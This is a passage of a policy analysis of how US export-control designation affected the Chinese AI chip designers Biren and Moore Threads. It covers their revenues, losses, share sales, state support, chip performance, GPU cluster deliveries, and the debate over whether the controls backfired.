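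The designation does not automatically cover Biren's undesignated subsidiaries, which leaves a smaller gap in the restrictions. Biren founded one of them, Shanghai Aoyan Technology, on 7 November 2023, three weeks after the designation. Biren says that its undesignated companies do not buy items subject to the EAR and have no plans to. If that is right, Biren is not using them to get restricted items from foreign suppliers, but this assurance too depends on Biren's suppliers having classified their products correctly.

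## Did the designation slow or help China's own AI chips?

Biren and Moore Threads both grew quickly after the designation. Their combined revenue rose from 186 million yuan (about $26 million) in 2023 to 2.5 billion yuan in 2025. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the designation helped them, because over the same years the United States also restricted Nvidia's sales to China, which left Chinese customers looking for other suppliers. The designation limited what the two firms could make, but the restrictions on Nvidia made it easier for them to sell.

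### Revenue and losses

| Period (million yuan) | Biren revenue | Biren net result | Moore Threads revenue | Moore Threads net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | −1,474 | 46 | −1,894 |
| 2023 | 62.0 | −1,744 | 124.0 | −1,703 |
| 2024 | 336.8 | −1,538 | 438.5 | −1,618 |
| 2025 | 1,034.6 | −16,493 | 1,505.5 | −1,001 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,235.5 | −377 | 1,737 | −12 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | – | 1,552 | +49 |

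Biren's figures come from its annual report and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Moore Threads' 2022 figures come from its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025), and its 2023–2025 figures come from its *2025年年度报告* (2026). The Shanghai Securities News reported Moore Threads' 2026 results in *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 2,000 percent higher than a year earlier, when it was only 58.9 million yuan (some reports give ten times that figure). Biren made almost all its 2025 sales in the second half of the year, and compared with that half, revenue grew 27 percent. Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue rose 1,774 percent from an unusually weak quarter in 2025, but 55 percent from the previous quarter.

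Biren lost 16.5 billion yuan in 2025, about sixteen times its revenue, but nearly all of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Early investors had the right to make Biren buy back their shares, and Biren had to record that right as a debt. The value of the debt rose by 15.5 billion yuan during 2025, as the flotation approached. According to Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, the rights ended with the flotation on 2 January 2026 and the debt became equity. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and flotation costs, Biren lost 874 million yuan in 2025, compared with 1,051 million in 2023.

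Moore Threads had told investors to expect a profit in 2027 at the earliest. It made a profit of 37.7 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but would have lost 131 million yuan without one-off items. It spent 3.3 billion yuan more cash on its operations than it took in. The company has linked this shortfall to larger production and strategic stockpiling.

Both firms sell their products for far more than they cost to make. Moore Threads' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 66 percent in 2025. Bu (2026) calculated in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that it fell to 54 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Biren's was 54 percent in 2025 and 43 percent in the first half of 2026. These margins are high for companies that probably pay more than Nvidia does for less advanced manufacturing. The most likely explanation is that their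 customers have few alternatives.

### Share sales and state support

Moore Threads' shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, on 5 December 2025. The company sold 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each, raising 8 billion yuan. At that price, it was worth 53.7 billion yuan, or about 122 times its 2024 revenue. The exchange's listing committee approved the application in under three months, the fastest approval on that board in 2025, according to a Chongqing newspaper article, *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025). By late January the share price had risen 446 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Moore Threads Projects 2025 Revenue to More Than Triple* (2026).

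A fifth of the new shares went to selected investors. Several were state-backed, including investment companies owned by local governments and a national fund for restructuring state enterprises. A fund linked to the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile already held shares.

Biren's flotation in Hong Kong raised 5.6 billion yuan after costs. In July 2026 it sold another 153 million shares for HK$7.04 billion, or about HK$46 a share, more than twice the highest price in its January offer. The Biren and Moore Threads flotations alone raised more than five times the two firms' combined revenue for 2025, so money for the next generation of chips is coming more from investors than from customers.

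Direct subsidies appear smaller. Biren's "other income" rose from 100 million yuan in 2024 to 290 million in 2025, mainly because of government grants. Moore Threads reported 28.8 million yuan of one-off grants in 2025, which excludes continuing grants tied to its ordinary business.

Beijing has probably helped more by influencing what companies buy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to meet US limits. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Nvidia therefore lost Chinese customers because of both US and Chinese policy.

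### What the current chips can do

Moore Threads' best chip on sale, the MTT S5000, went into mass production in 2025. This table compares its peak performance, as stated by the maker, with the equivalent figures for Biren's 2022 design, the BR100, and three Nvidia chips. The BR100 figure is for integer operations, while the others are for floating-point operations.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory | Manufacturing process |
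|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | 2,048 | 64 GB | TSMC, 7-nanometre |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | Up to 1,000 | 80 GB | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia H100 | About 1,980 | 80 GB | TSMC, 5-nanometre class |
| Nvidia H20 | About 300 | 96 GB | TSMC, 5-nanometre class |
| Nvidia B200 | About 4,500 | 192 GB | TSMC, 5-nanometre class |

On paper, the S5000 has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and less than a quarter of the newer B200's. It has over three times the computing power of the H20, but it can move only 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with about 4 for the H20. When a language model generates text, memory speed often limits it more than computing power does, so a customer could reasonably prefer the H20 for that work.

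The total processing performance (TPP) of Moore Threads' chips still rose from 461 for the S80 to 8,000 (1,000 × 8) for the S5000. AI products brought in none of the company's revenue in 2023 and 78 percent in 2024. Within about two years of the designation, Moore Threads was mass-producing an advanced chip, so BIS was right about the firm's direction.

Biren's products have changed less. The BR106 family, in mass production since January 2023, was still its flagship in 2025. Biren planned to launch the next family, the BR20X, in 2026, and was still preparing it for production at the end of June. That is more than three years between generations, during which Nvidia moved from the H100 to the B200. The designation can't explain all of this delay, because TSMC had already suspended Biren's production in October 2022. But after the designation, Biren had to find new suppliers for nearly everything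 while designing a new chip, which very likely delayed the chip further.

Both firms' chips are now in use in large clusters. Biren has supplied a 2,048-GPU cluster to a national computing centre, and several other clusters of about a thousand GPUs. It says customers have used the thousand-GPU clusters to train models that handle both text and images. Moore Threads has a cluster of more than 10,000 S5000s in service. The company reports that the cluster reaches 60 percent of its peak speed when training ordinary large models, and 40 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each piece of text.

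In early December 2026, Moore Threads announced in *关于面向大模型训练的20,000卡全功能GPU产品交付及智算集群点亮进展的自愿性披露公告* (2026) that it had supplied 20,000 S5000 GPUs for a single cluster, its largest delivery so far. The customer ordered them through server makers and distributors, had installed and switched on all of them, and will use the cluster mainly to train large models. Moore Threads warned that further orders were uncertain. It didn't disclose the customer's name, the price, the cluster's location or any results from a training run.

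Those 20,000 GPUs have about the same peak performance as 10,000 H100s. That is enough to train a substantial model, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s in one cluster in 2024. Moore Threads also plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD Cloud, part of the retailer JD.com. If they build it with S5000s, it would have about half the peak performance of xAI's 2024 cluster.

### Was it the designation or Nvidia's absence?

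The timing of Biren's growth suggests that the loss of Nvidia's chips drove it. Twenty months after the designation, Biren was still selling less than 10 million yuan of products a month. Its sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025, after American companies led by Nvidia stopped supplying AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*. Caixin Global also says the restrictions on Nvidia sped up the move to Chinese chips.

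Moore Threads fits this account less well. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 702 million yuan, 60 percent more than in all of 2024. The US began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025, which may have brought some orders forward. But the company's five largest customers provide more than 80 percent of its revenue, so a single large project can change its half-year results. It is therefore risky to infer much from the exact month its sales rose.

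To isolate the designation's effect, it is better to ask what the two firms could have bought without it. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval* (2025) correctly reports that the company lost access to TSMC in October 2023. But TSMC would have been off limits anyway for a chip like the S5000, whose total processing performance (TPP) is well over the general threshold of 4,800. The designation did additional harm by restricting production of weaker chips and access to American design software and equipment.

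The designation denied Biren and Moore Threads a useful option that other Chinese AI chip designers still had, which was to have TSMC make weaker chips that met the new export limits. BIS did not name MetaX, Enflame or Iluvatar in its October 2023 notice. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had given TSMC slower designs late in 2023 to stay within the limits.

MetaX, which began in the same year as Moore Threads, is the best comparison. MetaX's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) reports revenue of 1,644 million yuan in 2025, up 121 percent, which implies about 743 million in 2024. Moore Threads had revenue of 438 million yuan in 2024 and Biren 337 million, and both passed MetaX's 2024 figure only in 2025. This would fit a delay of about a year for the designated firms, but the comparison covers only three companies with different products, and MetaX also lost 789 million yuan in 2025.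 If BIS has since designated MetaX, the comparison is useful only for the earlier years.

A Chinese chip designer can succeed despite designation. BIS designated Huawei in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the following year, yet Huawei became China's largest designer of AI chips. BIS designated Cambricon, another AI chip company, in December 2022. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) proposes a dividend of 632 million yuan, equal to 30.7 percent of the company's 2025 profit, which implies a profit of about 2.1 billion yuan.

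Their success doesn't show that designation helped them. BIS tends to choose companies that look capable, so some would probably have done well anyway. Huawei had also built a large business and deep engineering resources before its designation. And both companies were selling into the market Nvidia was leaving.

### Did the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip controls as a whole a failure in May 2025. He argued that they gave Chinese rivals the motivation and government support to develop faster, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 percent to 50 percent over four years. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but Biren's and Moore Threads' sales since then support part of his argument.

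Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If the largest Chinese designer could make so few, a closed market alone would not give China the computing power it wanted. Kessler also warned against complacency, because China was investing heavily to raise both the number and quality of its chips.

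Market share estimates don't settle the question, partly because they cover different things. Biren's prospectus includes an estimate that Chinese companies held about 20 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's figure unless the two define the market differently. *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%* (Blackwood, 2026) gives Nvidia 97.6 percent of the Chinese market for general-purpose GPUs but doesn't date the figure. This category may leave out Huawei and Cambricon, whose AI chips aren't GPUs, and the figure can't describe the market after Nvidia stopped supplying it. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm TrendForce put Biren's 2025 share of China's AI chip market below 3 percent.

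According to the prospectus estimate, foreign companies still had about four-fifths of the market two years after the first chip controls, because Nvidia could sell slower versions of its chips. The market that Huang complained was protected became much more so in 2025, when those versions were also cut off.

Those who agree with Huang can answer Kessler that low output is temporary. Biren spent 1.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, 79 percent more than the year before. Moore Threads spent 1.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. If Nvidia had not left a gap in the market, the two firms would have had fewer customers and would probably have found it harder to raise money at such high valuations.

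Supporters of the controls can reply that money doesn't remove the manufacturing bottleneck. Both firms now pay for a lot of production in advance. Biren's prepayments for inventory and services more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 1.5 billion yuan. Moore Threads' prepayments rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.1 billion by mid-2025, and it told investors it had to order early and pay deposits. This looks like competition for scarce capacity, although fast-growing companies also need to order more. If every Chinese designer needs the same foundries, extra demand can raise prices and lengthen queues without producing many more chips.

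The second argument is stronger for now, though the first could become stronger if Chinese foundries expand quickly. But even if the controls as a whole did backfire, the limits on Nvidia would be mostly responsible. Washington could have imposed those limits without designating Biren or Moore Threads, which would then have had the same protected market and more freedom to choose suppliers.

The designation may have helped Biren and Moore Threads in one way, by forcing them to move to Chinese suppliers early. Moore Threads' founder, Zhang Jianzhong, told investors on 1 December 2026 that the company began the move in 2023, and he credited it with the on-time delivery of the 20,000 GPUs (Faisal, 2026, *Moore Threads Delivers 20,000 GPUs for a Single AI Cluster*). Biren similarly claims that its secured manufacturing capacity is becoming an advantage over its competitors. As Washington tightened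 its foundry rules, rivals that had stayed with TSMC had to look for Chinese capacity that Biren and Moore Threads had already begun to reserve.
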